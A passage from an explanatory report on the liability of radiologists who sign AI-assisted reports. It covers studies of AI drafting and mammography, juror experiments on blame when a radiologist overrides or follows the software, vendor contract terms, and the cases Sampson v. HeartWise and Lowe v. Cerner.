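When software drafts the report, the radiologist starts with finished text, in which an overlooked tumour can appear as a sentence saying that the lungs are clear. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review from 2026, describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers judged both AI drafts and radiologists' reports. They found missed findings in 18.5% of their assessments of the drafts, compared with 17.8% for the radiologists' reports, and false findings in 11.3%, compared with 9.7%. The drafts were nearly as good as the radiologists' reports, but their errors were more often omissions, which are harder to catch.

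In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), a board-certified radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors. The median time per report was 573 seconds with templates and 435 seconds with drafts. An independent radiologist counted 0.38 clinically significant errors per report with templates and 0.27 with drafts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

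This is the most encouraging result in the literature for the signer of an AI-drafted report, but it rests on only 30 signed reports that began as drafts, and about half of those drafts had planted errors. The screen also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether true or false. The highlights help a reader catch an invented finding, but they can't mark one that the draft leaves out. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that sells radiology AI.

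The larger studies measure averages. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, examined 11,980 X-ray readings with AI drafts in live care at Northwestern Medicine. Documentation was 15.5% more efficient, and reviewers saw no change in clinical accuracy. That is good evidence that AI drafting does not degrade reports in general, but weaker evidence about the unusual draft that omits a cancer, because a few such failures would barely change an average over thousands of mostly routine films. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026) found that junior radiologists who edited AI drafts wrote better reports than those who wrote from scratch, scoring 4.36 against 4.12 for quality. However, a senior radiologist reviewed every report before it went out, so the juniors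 were not the last check.

Two results suggest that radiologists check AI drafts less as they get used to them, and that proofreading is a weak defence against mistakes. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI drafts. By the end, their reading time had fallen from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without changing a word had risen from 54.6% to 60.2%. The researchers said this did not necessarily affect accuracy, and they may be right, since many drafts needed no change. Shen and colleagues (2026) had residents proofread emergency radiology reports. The residents caught 25% and 50% of the critical omissions, while a language model caught all of them. Adding a second program may therefore catch more omissions than telling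 tired radiologists to proofread harder.

### Why patients may still be better off

The strongest evidence for AI-supported reading comes from a randomised trial of 105,934 women in a Swedish screening programme, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

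AI-supported reading found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI-supported reading found more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this measure, and it did, but the lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

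Because this was a randomised trial with real patients, it deserves far more weight than any reader experiment in deciding whether to use the software. Its result is still compatible with the experiments, because the trial counted all the cancers that radiologists and the software found together, while Taib's team deliberately collected and studied only cases where the software had failed. A program can help radiologists on the many cancers it flags, hurt them on the few it misses, and still produce a large net gain.

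Other results also favour the software. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports a prospective study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to about that of breast specialists. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), the AI model alone did better on chest X-rays than the residents and students using it. Those readers would presumably have done better if they had overruled it less.

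Radiologists can also be more likely to correct a mistake by software than one by a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right final decision after a mistaken first opinion from AI as after one from a human. But final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI made more errors, raising too many false alarms at the chosen threshold.

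### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 scans show disease, and the software flags 90 of them and misses 10. A radiologist working alone finds disease in 80 of the 100, including 8 of the 10 that the software misses. With the software, the same radiologist finds disease in 88 of the 90 flagged scans but only 4 of the 10 unflagged ones.

| Scans showing disease | Found by radiologist alone | Found by radiologist with software | Change |
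|---|---|---|---|
| 90 flagged by the software | 72 | 88 | +16 |
| 10 missed by the software | 8 | 4 | −4 |
| All 100 | 80 | 92 | +12 |

Misses fall from 20 to 8, so any patient should prefer the second column. Six of the remaining eight misses are scans that the software did not flag. The radiologist found four of the ten unflagged cases, but would have found eight alone. If those four are among the eight, then four of the six misses are new, meaning that the radiologist would have caught them without the software. The other two misses are overrides, in which the software flagged the disease and the radiologist decided against it.

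The example's invented figures are close to the measured ones. On cancers that the software missed, detection by Taib's readers fell from 71% to 39%, compared with 80% to 40% in the example. The example slightly overstates how well a radiologist does without the software. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists tend to be hard for AI too, so a real radiologist working alone might find fewer than eight of the ten cancers, leaving fewer correct detections for the software to prevent.

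The example also leaves out the healthy scans, which explain much of the difficulty. In the Swedish trial's AI group, about eight women in every thousand had a cancer found at screening or before the next round. At that rate, the 100 diseased scans would be mixed in with more than 12,000 healthy ones, and the radiologist would see a cancer that the software had missed about once in 1,250 scans. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare when the software is right nearly every time.

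A hospital's records can't show whether the signer and the software would make the same errors, because nobody knows what the signer would have found alone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes an audit that would come close to showing this by checking radiologists and software against a reference standard on the same cases. The audit is so far only a concept, and the paper's authors know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires such a comparison.

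In this example, pairing a radiologist with the software can help patients and still expose the signer to errors that the software induced. The signer has 12 fewer misses to answer for, but four of the remaining eight are hard to defend because the disease is visible. The signer would have found it without the software, and an expert who later reads the scan unaided probably will too. The vendor's threshold and the hospital's choice of what to display helped cause those four misses, but only the radiologist signed the reports.

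## Whom do jurors blame when the radiologist and the software disagree?

Real trials provide little evidence about whether jurors would consider the software's part in a radiologist's mistake. Most malpractice cases settle privately, and the others can take years. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts see few precedents for how AI might change malpractice liability in radiology. Researchers have therefore invented cases and asked ordinary people to judge them.

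### The missed bleed and the missed cancer

Michael Bernstein, an experimental psychologist at Brown University, and colleagues published the main experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In it, 652 American adults read about a radiologist who missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. The patient was left with irreversible brain damage. Another 682 read about a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, and that patient died. In both stories the patient or the family sued. Participants then answered yes or no to one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" (quoted in Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). The researchers counted "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

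Chance decided which of five versions of the story each person read. One version mentioned no AI. In two versions the software had missed the abnormality as well, and in the other two it had flagged it. One version of each pair also gave an error rate. Where the software had missed the abnormality, participants learned its false omission rate, the share of the scans it clears that do show disease, which was 1%. Where it had flagged the abnormality, they learned its false discovery rate, the share of its flags that are false alarms, which was 50%. The results below come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

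| What participants read about the software | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

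More than half of the participants blamed the radiologist even when there was no software in the story, so most of the blame in these cases has nothing to do with AI. When the radiologist overrode a correct flag from the software, that share rose by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 13 for the cancer. When the software had also missed the abnormality, the share was slightly lower than without AI, but chance could easily explain the difference in both cases.

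### What the error rates changed

Bernstein told Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, that the extra blame arises because people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". The bleed case supports this explanation. When participants knew that half of the software's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the plaintiff dropped by 24 points, to slightly below the level without AI.

The cancer case supports him much less, because the same information lowered the share by under six points. With only about 136 people reading each version, a difference that small could be due to chance. The researchers suggested that participants may have thought the two diseases and their outcomes differed in severity. Either way, a defence lawyer could not count on the error rate to remove the penalty for an override.

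It is also odd that a 50% false discovery rate helped the radiologist so much. At that rate, half of flagged patients do have a bleed. In the story, the treating doctor needed to rule out a bleed before giving t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse, so a radiologist who knew the figure would have had good reason to look very hard before dismissing the flag. Participants may have assumed that flags were nearly always right, in which case the figure would have surprised them and made overriding a flag seem like a normal part of the job. The researchers proposed a looser explanation, that hearing about one party's unavoidable errors makes people more forgiving of another's.

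Participants told of the 1% false omission rate may have reasoned that if software that rarely misses a bleed had missed this one, the bleed must have been hard to see. Or they may simply have become more forgiving on hearing that machines make mistakes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but the difference matters in court, because jurors can tell little about how good the software is from its false omission rate. Suppose that ten of every 1,000 scans show a bleed. A program that never flags anything would clear all 1,000 and be wrong about ten, a false omission rate of 1%. In the bleed case, hearing this figure cut the share of participants siding with the plaintiff from 50% to 34%, even though a useless program could match it. Jurors who hear it should also hear what share of bleeds the software finds.

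### One look or two

Most of the same team then tested whether the sign-off arrangement affects blame. In the experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 adults read versions of the earlier brain bleed story. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the researchers first told them that a radiologist must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. In one version, the software flagged the scan and the radiologist then looked at it once. In the other, the radiologist read the scan without the software, then read it again after the software flagged it. Both versions ended with the same wrong report and brain damage.

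Of the 142 people who read about the single look, 106 (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of the 140 (52.9%) who read about two looks. The single look made participants about 40% more likely to side with the plaintiff, somewhat less than the "almost 50%" in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The 74.7% is close to the 72.9% from the earlier experiment with the same story, which suggests that the override penalty is reliable, at least for this case. The 52.9% is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who had no software.

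Legally, the participants' leniency makes sense. A malpractice suit depends on whether the radiologist was careful, and someone who looks twice has taken more care than someone who looks once, even if both get it wrong. But in the version with two looks, the radiologist had also formed an opinion before seeing the flag, so the experiment cannot show whether jurors were rewarding the extra look or the independent opinion. It also provides no evidence on how they would judge two looks when the software had missed the bleed too.

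It also doesn't show that a second look catches more bleeds. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists who read the mammogram before seeing the advice followed wrong advice almost as often as those who saw it from the start. Reading twice may therefore do more to protect the radiologist in court than to protect the patient.

Bernstein acknowledged in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that interpreting images twice would take longer, and said that each practice must weigh this against the legal benefit. His experiment did not measure the delay, because participants read a story about a case and no radiologists were timed. Every scan would take extra time, while the legal benefit would arise only in the rare case that ends in a lawsuit.

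If a hospital shows the software's flags from the start to save time, its radiologists can expect more blame for the same mistake, even though they may have had no say in that decision. Of the findings in the juror experiments, this one best fits Elish's account of the crumple zone. The 22-point gap came entirely from the workflow, since the radiologist's error and the harm were the same in both versions.

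### Accepting or rejecting advice about treatment

Like Bernstein's team, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found an override penalty, but outside radiology. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, they asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was always harmed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means less blame.

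In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same story (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). These are the average ratings from American adults in both rounds.

| Doctor's decision | Dose given | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 900 mg | 5.77 | 5.45 |
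| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 4,500 mg | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 900 mg | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4,500 mg | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In 2020, doctors who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than doctors who gave the same dose against its advice, whether that dose was 900 mg or 4,500 mg. Giving the standard dose raised the score by only 0.68 points. Participants seem to have cared more about whether the doctor agreed with the software than about whether the treatment was standard.

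By 2023, agreeing with the AI added 0.42 points, about a third as much as in the earlier round. Tacconelli and colleagues present their result as a successful replication, and the pattern did hold, since accepting advice to give the standard dose again scored highest and rejecting it lowest. The drop may not reflect a real change in opinion, because the two rounds used different survey companies and both excluded many people who failed attention checks. It is still a reason not to treat the size of the penalty for rejecting the software as fixed.

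Tobia's team also noticed that the two most favourable ratings went to doctors who had followed advice that turned out to be wrong for the patient. The two doctors who rejected good advice were rated less favourably. A doctor who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to follow the software even when it is mistaken, though the team stressed that a doctor who is confident the advice will cause harm should still reject it.

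Their design had no version without AI, so it could not show whether agreeing with the software protects a doctor from blame or disagreeing with it increases the blame. Bernstein's experiment had such a version, and its results suggest that disagreeing increases the blame. Radiologists whose software had made the same mistake fared about as well as radiologists with no software, and only those who had overridden a correct flag fared clearly worse.

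German courts rely heavily on physicians they appoint as experts. Tacconelli and colleagues presented the chemotherapy scenario to 248 hospital doctors in Germany. The doctors were more lenient overall than the American public, but they too rated rejecting the AI's standard-dose advice (5.31) as less reasonable than accepting it (6.03). Expert testimony may therefore reduce the penalty for rejecting AI advice without removing it.

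### Is the blame misplaced?

Three researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the University of Texas at Austin argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2025 that doctors are in a "no-win" position, because they must rely on AI to reduce errors and also know when to override it. A doctor can go wrong by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice, and often cannot tell how the software reached its result. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* (2025) reports that one of the researchers, Christopher Myers, compared this to expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

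Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) summarises the research they relied on, in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health care organisations or regulators. They wrote that because people think the human operator controls the technology, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". This is very close to Elish's argument, but their article is an opinion piece that interprets other people's findings. The word "unduly" also needs a separate defence, because blame based on control is misplaced only if people overestimate that control.

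The wider literature is also less uniform than the article suggests. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the plan for a Romanian study of AI in facial surgery, reviews surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible, while physicians more often named developers and institutions. It also mentions experiments in which participants blamed institutions more when AI was involved in harm. Physicians have an interest in blaming somebody else, but the public may overlook parties it never sees. Radiologists were divided in a European Society of Radiology survey described in *Radiologist burnout*, where 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

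Bernstein's experiments show how harshly people judge a radiologist in different circumstances, but not how they divide the blame. Participants judged only the radiologist, so they had no way to say that the hospital was mostly at fault or that the vendor should pay.

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure of the automated system. The idea doesn't fit a radiologist who overrides the software when it correctly flags a bleed, because the error is the radiologist's. The radiologist also had an unusual amount of control, with a warning on the screen, the scan open and the authority to report the bleed. It seems reasonable to judge this person more severely than someone who had no warning. The highest figures in Bernstein's study, which also get the most press attention, are therefore poor evidence of misplaced blame.

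But some of the extra blame was unreasonable. Participants knew the flag was correct, while the radiologist had to decide without knowing. They also saw one override that went wrong and none of the times the same radiologist had rightly dismissed a false alarm. In the bleed case, the extra blame disappeared once participants had a realistic figure for the software's accuracy, so it rested partly on a false belief about the software. The first two problems affect any malpractice trial, since only patients who come to harm sue. The third is specific to AI, and evidence about accuracy can correct it.

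The case closest to a crumple zone is one where the software also misses the abnormality. In Taib's experiment, radiologists found far fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked than they had found without it. If software can lower a radiologist's chance of seeing a tumour, a radiologist who misses an unmarked one had less control than a radiologist working alone. Yet Bernstein's participants blamed the two radiologists about equally. This is understandable, because nothing in the story told them that software can have this effect. A real jury would know only if an expert witness explained it.

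### From survey answers to verdicts

None of these participants sat on a jury. They read a short story online and answered alone, with no testimony, cross-examination or deliberation. Xi and Shroff note that Bernstein's participants had less detail than real jurors would. Tobia and colleagues point out that a trial would typically have experts on both sides, one for following the AI's advice and one against. In a real dispute about a scan, experts would also argue over whether the abnormality was visible at all, which was a given in these stories.

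The survey question covers only part of a lawsuit, too. A plaintiff must also prove that the mistake caused the injury, and a judge can end a case before it reaches a jury if the evidence of carelessness is too weak. The percentages therefore measure the share of people who, given the bare facts, think the radiologist was not careful enough, not the chances of losing a lawsuit.

Group decisions could make the effect of a flag larger than the individual answers suggest. Suppose twelve jurors are a random draw from people like Bernstein's participants. In the bleed case, 56.3% of participants sided with the plaintiff when there was no AI, and 72.9% did when the software had flagged the bleed. About 56% of juries would then start with a majority for the plaintiff without AI, and about 92% would with the flag. If the initial majority usually prevails, a difference of 17 points between individuals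 becomes one of 36 points between juries. This calculation leaves out everything that happens during a trial, and a good expert witness for the defence might reverse the result.

The results probably matter most in settlement talks, where both sides estimate what a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the 2026 experiment, said such information could help a hospital decide whether to settle, whether to buy an AI product, and how its doctors should work with it. If lawyers believe that overriding a correct flag loses cases, that belief will affect settlements even if it is partly wrong.

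### The pressure to agree with the software

Bettelheim reports that one of Bernstein's concerns is defensive medicine, which means ordering tests or treatment mainly to avoid a lawsuit. A radiologist who thinks a flagged spot is harmless can dismiss it and risk being blamed, or report it as suspicious and recommend another scan. If the spot turns out to be harmless, the patient has had an unnecessary test but is unlikely to sue. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described the radiologist's incentive: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that patients go through anxiety and follow-up tests, and that everyone pays through higher health care spending.

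Suppose the software flags 100 scans and half of the flags are false alarms, as in Bernstein's story. A radiologist who accepts every flag sends 50 healthy patients for more tests. Another radiologist dismisses 45 of the false alarms but also, by mistake, two of the correct flags. That spares 45 people a needless test but misses two patients with the disease. If those two sue, the jurors will hear about their scans and probably not about the 45 people who were spared.

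Which radiologist serves patients better depends on the disease. Missing two brain bleeds could easily be worse than 45 repeat scans, but missing two small, slow-growing nodules might do less harm than the scans. Some pressure to take flags seriously is useful because it discourages careless overrides, but fear of a lawsuit pushes the radiologist towards accepting the flag in both situations.

*Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of the Society of Breast Imaging in which over 52% of respondents named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, making it the third most common. It also notes that some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. A patient's lawyer could then show which warning the radiologist had overridden.

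The juror experiments cannot show whether this fear changes how radiologists read scans, because no radiologists took part. The fear could have contributed to the fall in rejected flags that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found in hospital records, but that fall has other possible explanations.

If fear does have this effect, it leads to more tests and also makes the signature a less reliable record of the radiologist's own judgement. When a radiologist believes a spot is harmless but reports it as suspicious, nobody reading the report later could tell that he or she had disagreed with the software.

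## How do contracts and courts direct liability to the signer?

If a radiologist fails to report a cancer, the patient can try to sue the radiologist, the hospital and the company that made the software. In the United States the radiologist is usually the easiest to sue, and software vendors' contracts tend to protect the vendors from the loss. Courts have ruled on very few injuries involving AI, so most of the evidence comes from lawsuits over older medical software.

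### Why the claim starts with the radiologist

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a tumour, the software leaves it unmarked, and the radiologist signs a report that does not mention it. In a malpractice suit, the patient has to show that the radiologist owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and thereby caused an injury. The signed report identifies who was responsible for the reading. Other radiologists can look at the same image and testify about whether a careful colleague would have seen the tumour, so the patient's lawyer doesn't need to know how the software works.

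A radiologist who missed a finding can't defend the miss just by showing that the software missed it too, because the jury has to decide what a careful radiologist would have reported. That may change if relying on such software becomes normal practice. Physicians already have some protection where the software is hard to check. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) point out that a program may work well for some groups of patients and badly for others, which makes it difficult to prove that a physician should have distrusted its output for a particular patient. This helps a doctor who relied on a risk score more than a radiologist, who could check the image.

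A claim against the maker is harder. Product liability applies to defective products, so the patient may first have to persuade the court that software is a product. Most American decisions suggested that computerised information is not, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023). The patient then has to prove a defect, and a missed tumour doesn't prove one, because even a well-made program misses some.

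Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside health care. They found that plaintiffs struggled when they could show that the software had made an error but not how and why. Most states also require proof that a reasonable, safer design was available. For an AI model, that may mean paying experts to explain a system whose reasoning is very hard to reconstruct. Settlements leave no judicial opinion, so the 51 decisions can't show how often patients recover money from vendors, but they show what a patient must prove in court.

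In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Mello thought that an opaque program that performs badly is probably less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers will find it hard to prove that the opaque one caused the harm. She also expected tools that keep a person involved to create more liability for hospitals and clinicians, because a lawyer can connect the error to what that person did with the output.

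The patient could argue instead that the maker gave too little warning. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker meets its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the physician, because the physician knows the patient and can weigh the risk. If the manual for a chest X-ray program warns that the program can miss small tumours and that the radiologist must read the whole image, the patient will probably lose on this point. The autopilot maker Bendix won its case in 1962 on similar grounds, because its manual had described the danger.

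Federal law also bars some claims against device makers. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients cannot use state law to challenge the safety or effectiveness of a device that has premarket approval, the strictest review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a suit over a device that the FDA had only cleared as substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Almost all AI devices on the US market were cleared this way, and by 2024 only three had premarket approval, so the bar protects few makers of radiology software.

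### What vendors put in their contracts

When a hospital buys radiology software, its contract with the vendor allocates losses between them. The contract may leave the final decision on every patient to the clinician. A liability cap limits how much the vendor can owe the hospital, and an indemnification clause requires one party to cover the other's losses from claims. None of these terms stops a patient from suing the vendor, because the patient didn't sign the contract. They mostly determine who pays after the patient wins or settles.

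In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Olga Mack, a lawyer affiliated with Stanford's CodeX centre, compares AI vendor contracts with ordinary contracts for software sold as an online service. Her counts come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
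| Contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Vendor commits to complying with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Software vendors of all kinds normally cap their liability. AI vendors stand out much more for how little they promise about their products. A hospital whose program misses more tumours than its documentation suggests may have no warranty to invoke. The sample covers AI contracts in every sector, though, and a large hospital system can probably negotiate better terms than a small company buying a chatbot.

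A cap can make an indemnification clause nearly worthless. Suppose a hospital pays $100,000 a year for software, and the vendor agrees to cover claims arising from the software's errors, but the contract caps the vendor's total liability at one year's fees. If a jury awards $2 million over a missed cancer, the vendor pays $100,000, and the other $1.9 million falls on the radiologist, the hospital and their insurers. *5 Key Contracting Considerations for Digital Health Companies Working with AI Vendors*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, warns about caps tied only to fees and about vendors who exclude liability for content their AI generates.

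*AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes remedies for buyers that include "supercaps", which are higher liability limits for high-risk uses, and clauses that divide the loss according to where the error came from. Mello and Guha suggest that developers should pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals for poor deployment or misuse. That division is sensible but would be hard to apply when the program and the radiologist miss the same tumour. The parties would have to agree on each side's percentage in advance or argue about it afterwards.

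It is less clear whether hospitals obtain such terms. Mello thought in 2024 that hospitals were in a strong position because many developers wanted their business and their data. But Healio (2024) reported that the vendor usually supplies the draft contract, and included advice that medical practices "push back hard" and demand indemnification for the system's errors. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) was still urging health care buyers to get robust indemnification, and Medical Economics (2026) reported that many practices were signing without a clear answer on what happens if an AI recommendation contributes to a clinical error. By contrast, Digital Diagnostics, which makes a program that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance for the program and accepts liability for injuries arising from it.

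Even a good indemnity may not protect the signer. American radiologists often work for independent groups, and a vendor's promise to cover the hospital's losses does not automatically cover a radiologist whom the hospital doesn't employ. The radiologist may never have seen the contract.

Disclaimers can still define the signer's job. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece addressed to psychiatrists, recommends that clinicians read each one as an instruction. If a vendor writes that output may contain errors, the clinician should find them. This is good practical advice, but it also shows the weakness of such clauses. A vendor can tell radiologists to find every error, but Taib's experiment suggests that using the software makes its omissions harder to find.

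### Sampson v. HeartWise

Joshua Sampson's father died of a congenital heart defect in December 2014. Sampson was 29 and wanted to know whether he had inherited it. On 21 August 2015, he went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. The clinic offered a heart screening programme under licence from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas. The Alabama Supreme Court described what followed in its opinion of 26 May 2023, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.

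Clinic staff tested Sampson and sent the measurements to Austin, where HeartWise employees entered them into the company's software. The software compared the results with fixed protocols and labelled each one normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the results. The report listed the ultrasound measurements of Sampson's left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as normal. Saylor had read the electrocardiogram himself and judged it normal. But he testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died, and that he did not believe HeartWise had received them.

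On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and his mother. According to his mother, Sampson asked whether he was healthy and could go on with his life, and the nurse practitioner said yes. Sampson collapsed at home on 5 October and died that day. A private autopsy found that hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease of the heart muscle, had caused a fatal disturbance of his heart rhythm.

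His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors for wrongful death. She argued that all of them had been negligent, and that HeartWise and the clinic had also misled her husband about what the programme could do. The judge ruled for all the defendants before trial, and she appealed.

The negligence theory against HeartWise failed again, and no justice dissented on that point. Under HeartWise's licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The justices reasoned that it could therefore be at fault only for entering data wrongly or for having inaccurate protocols, and Alicia Sampson had alleged neither. She complained about failures to interpret the tests, diagnose the disease and refer her husband to a cardiologist, and those tasks belonged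 to the doctors.

Her own experts also offered little evidence against HeartWise. The cardiologist who testified for her said that the programme suited people in their fifties, that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it, and that he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal, she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but she had not pleaded this and neither expert had said it. The court added that the errors she described were errors of medical care, which Alabama's medical liability statute governs, and she had conceded that the statute did not apply to HeartWise.

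The fraud theory against HeartWise survived. The company's advertising promised to end "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis". Sampson's mother testified that the family had probably looked at the website together before deciding to go, and the majority thought a jury could infer that it had helped persuade him. Justice Cook disagreed, noting that Sampson had written "Sister" in answer to a form's question about how he had heard of the clinic. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false or had contributed to the death, because HeartWise had not raised those points before the trial judge. The fraud theory against the clinic failed because Sampson saw its waiting-room poster and brochures only after arriving for his appointment.

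The Supreme Court also revived the negligence allegations against Nixon and Saylor, but only for a procedural reason. The doctors had asked the trial judge to dismiss only the fraud allegations, so the judge should not have ruled on negligence. Two justices dissented because Alicia Sampson had not first raised this mistake with the trial judge. The Supreme Court did not consider whether the doctors should have looked at the images or questioned the report.

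Summaries of the case have oversimplified it. Mello and Guha wrote that it could go to trial because of the allegation that the doctors should have scrutinised the software's recommendation. In *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, Hogan Lovells presents the licence as the reason HeartWise avoided the negligence claim, and suggests that vendors can reduce their litigation risk by making clear that an AI tool is only an aid to a doctor's judgement. The licence mattered a great deal, but the justices also relied on omissions in the complaint and the lack of evidence against the software. They treated HeartWise as responsible for accurate protocols. A patient whose expert could show that a program's protocols were wrong might therefore get further, even if the licence contained an identical clause.

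The court used the licence to decide what HeartWise owed Joshua Sampson, although he never signed it. A radiology vendor with a similar clause could argue that interpreting the scan was entirely the signer's job. The vendor would also face less risk from its advertising than HeartWise did. The fraud theory depended on evidence that the patient had seen the company's promises and acted on them, and most radiology patients don't know which software the hospital uses.

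Nixon and Saylor are poor examples of a moral crumple zone, although the negligence theory failed against the vendor but not against them. They owned the clinic, offered the programme to a man of the wrong age for it, and were responsible for images that nobody read. A radiologist who studied every image using software the hospital had chosen would have much more reason to complain about the same clause.

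### Lowe v. Cerner

A software maker did much worse in the Fourth Circuit's *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022). The software only transmitted doctors' orders and involved no AI, but the case depended on a physician's electronic signature.

On 5 April 2016, Alexandria Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25, at the Virginia Hospital Center. Because Taylor had sleep apnoea, which interrupts breathing during sleep, she wanted a device to monitor his blood oxygen continuously from that afternoon. She entered the order in Cerner's software at 4:34 p.m. and picked "once" from a menu. She did not know that this choice set the start time to 10 a.m. the next day, a default the hospital had chosen to suit its pharmacy. The order screen still showed 4:34 p.m. because of a display that Cerner had built in and the hospital could not change.

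The software then put the order at the bottom of a list of 30 for Booth to sign. The correct start time, 10 a.m., was in the list, but she would have had to scroll across several screens to see it. The software let her approve all 30 orders at once without scrolling, and she did. Taylor went through the night without the monitor, and nurses missed a check of his vital signs that was due at about 9 a.m. Booth found him unresponsive at about 10:30. He had suffered brain damage and can no longer walk or bathe by himself.

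Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, then sought $50 million from Cerner. The trial judge ruled for Cerner without a trial. On 29 November 2022, the appeals court reversed that ruling two to one. The majority held that a jury could find two design defects, the display of an outdated start time and a signing screen that let a physician approve orders without seeing them. Lowe's experts had tied both to published standards for health record software.

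The trial judge had also faulted Lowe's experts for not ruling out Booth, the nurses and the hospital as causes. The majority held that this misstated Virginia law, under which an injury can have several legal causes and each negligent party is liable. To avoid liability by blaming others, Cerner would have to prove that its own negligence had not contributed "in the slightest degree". The majority also let the failure-to-warn claim proceed, because a doctor at another hospital had complained in 2009 that the software had delayed a patient's medication until the next day. Cerner owed warnings to physicians who used the software, and Booth had received none about the default. The learned intermediary doctrine does not protect a maker that failed to warn the physician.

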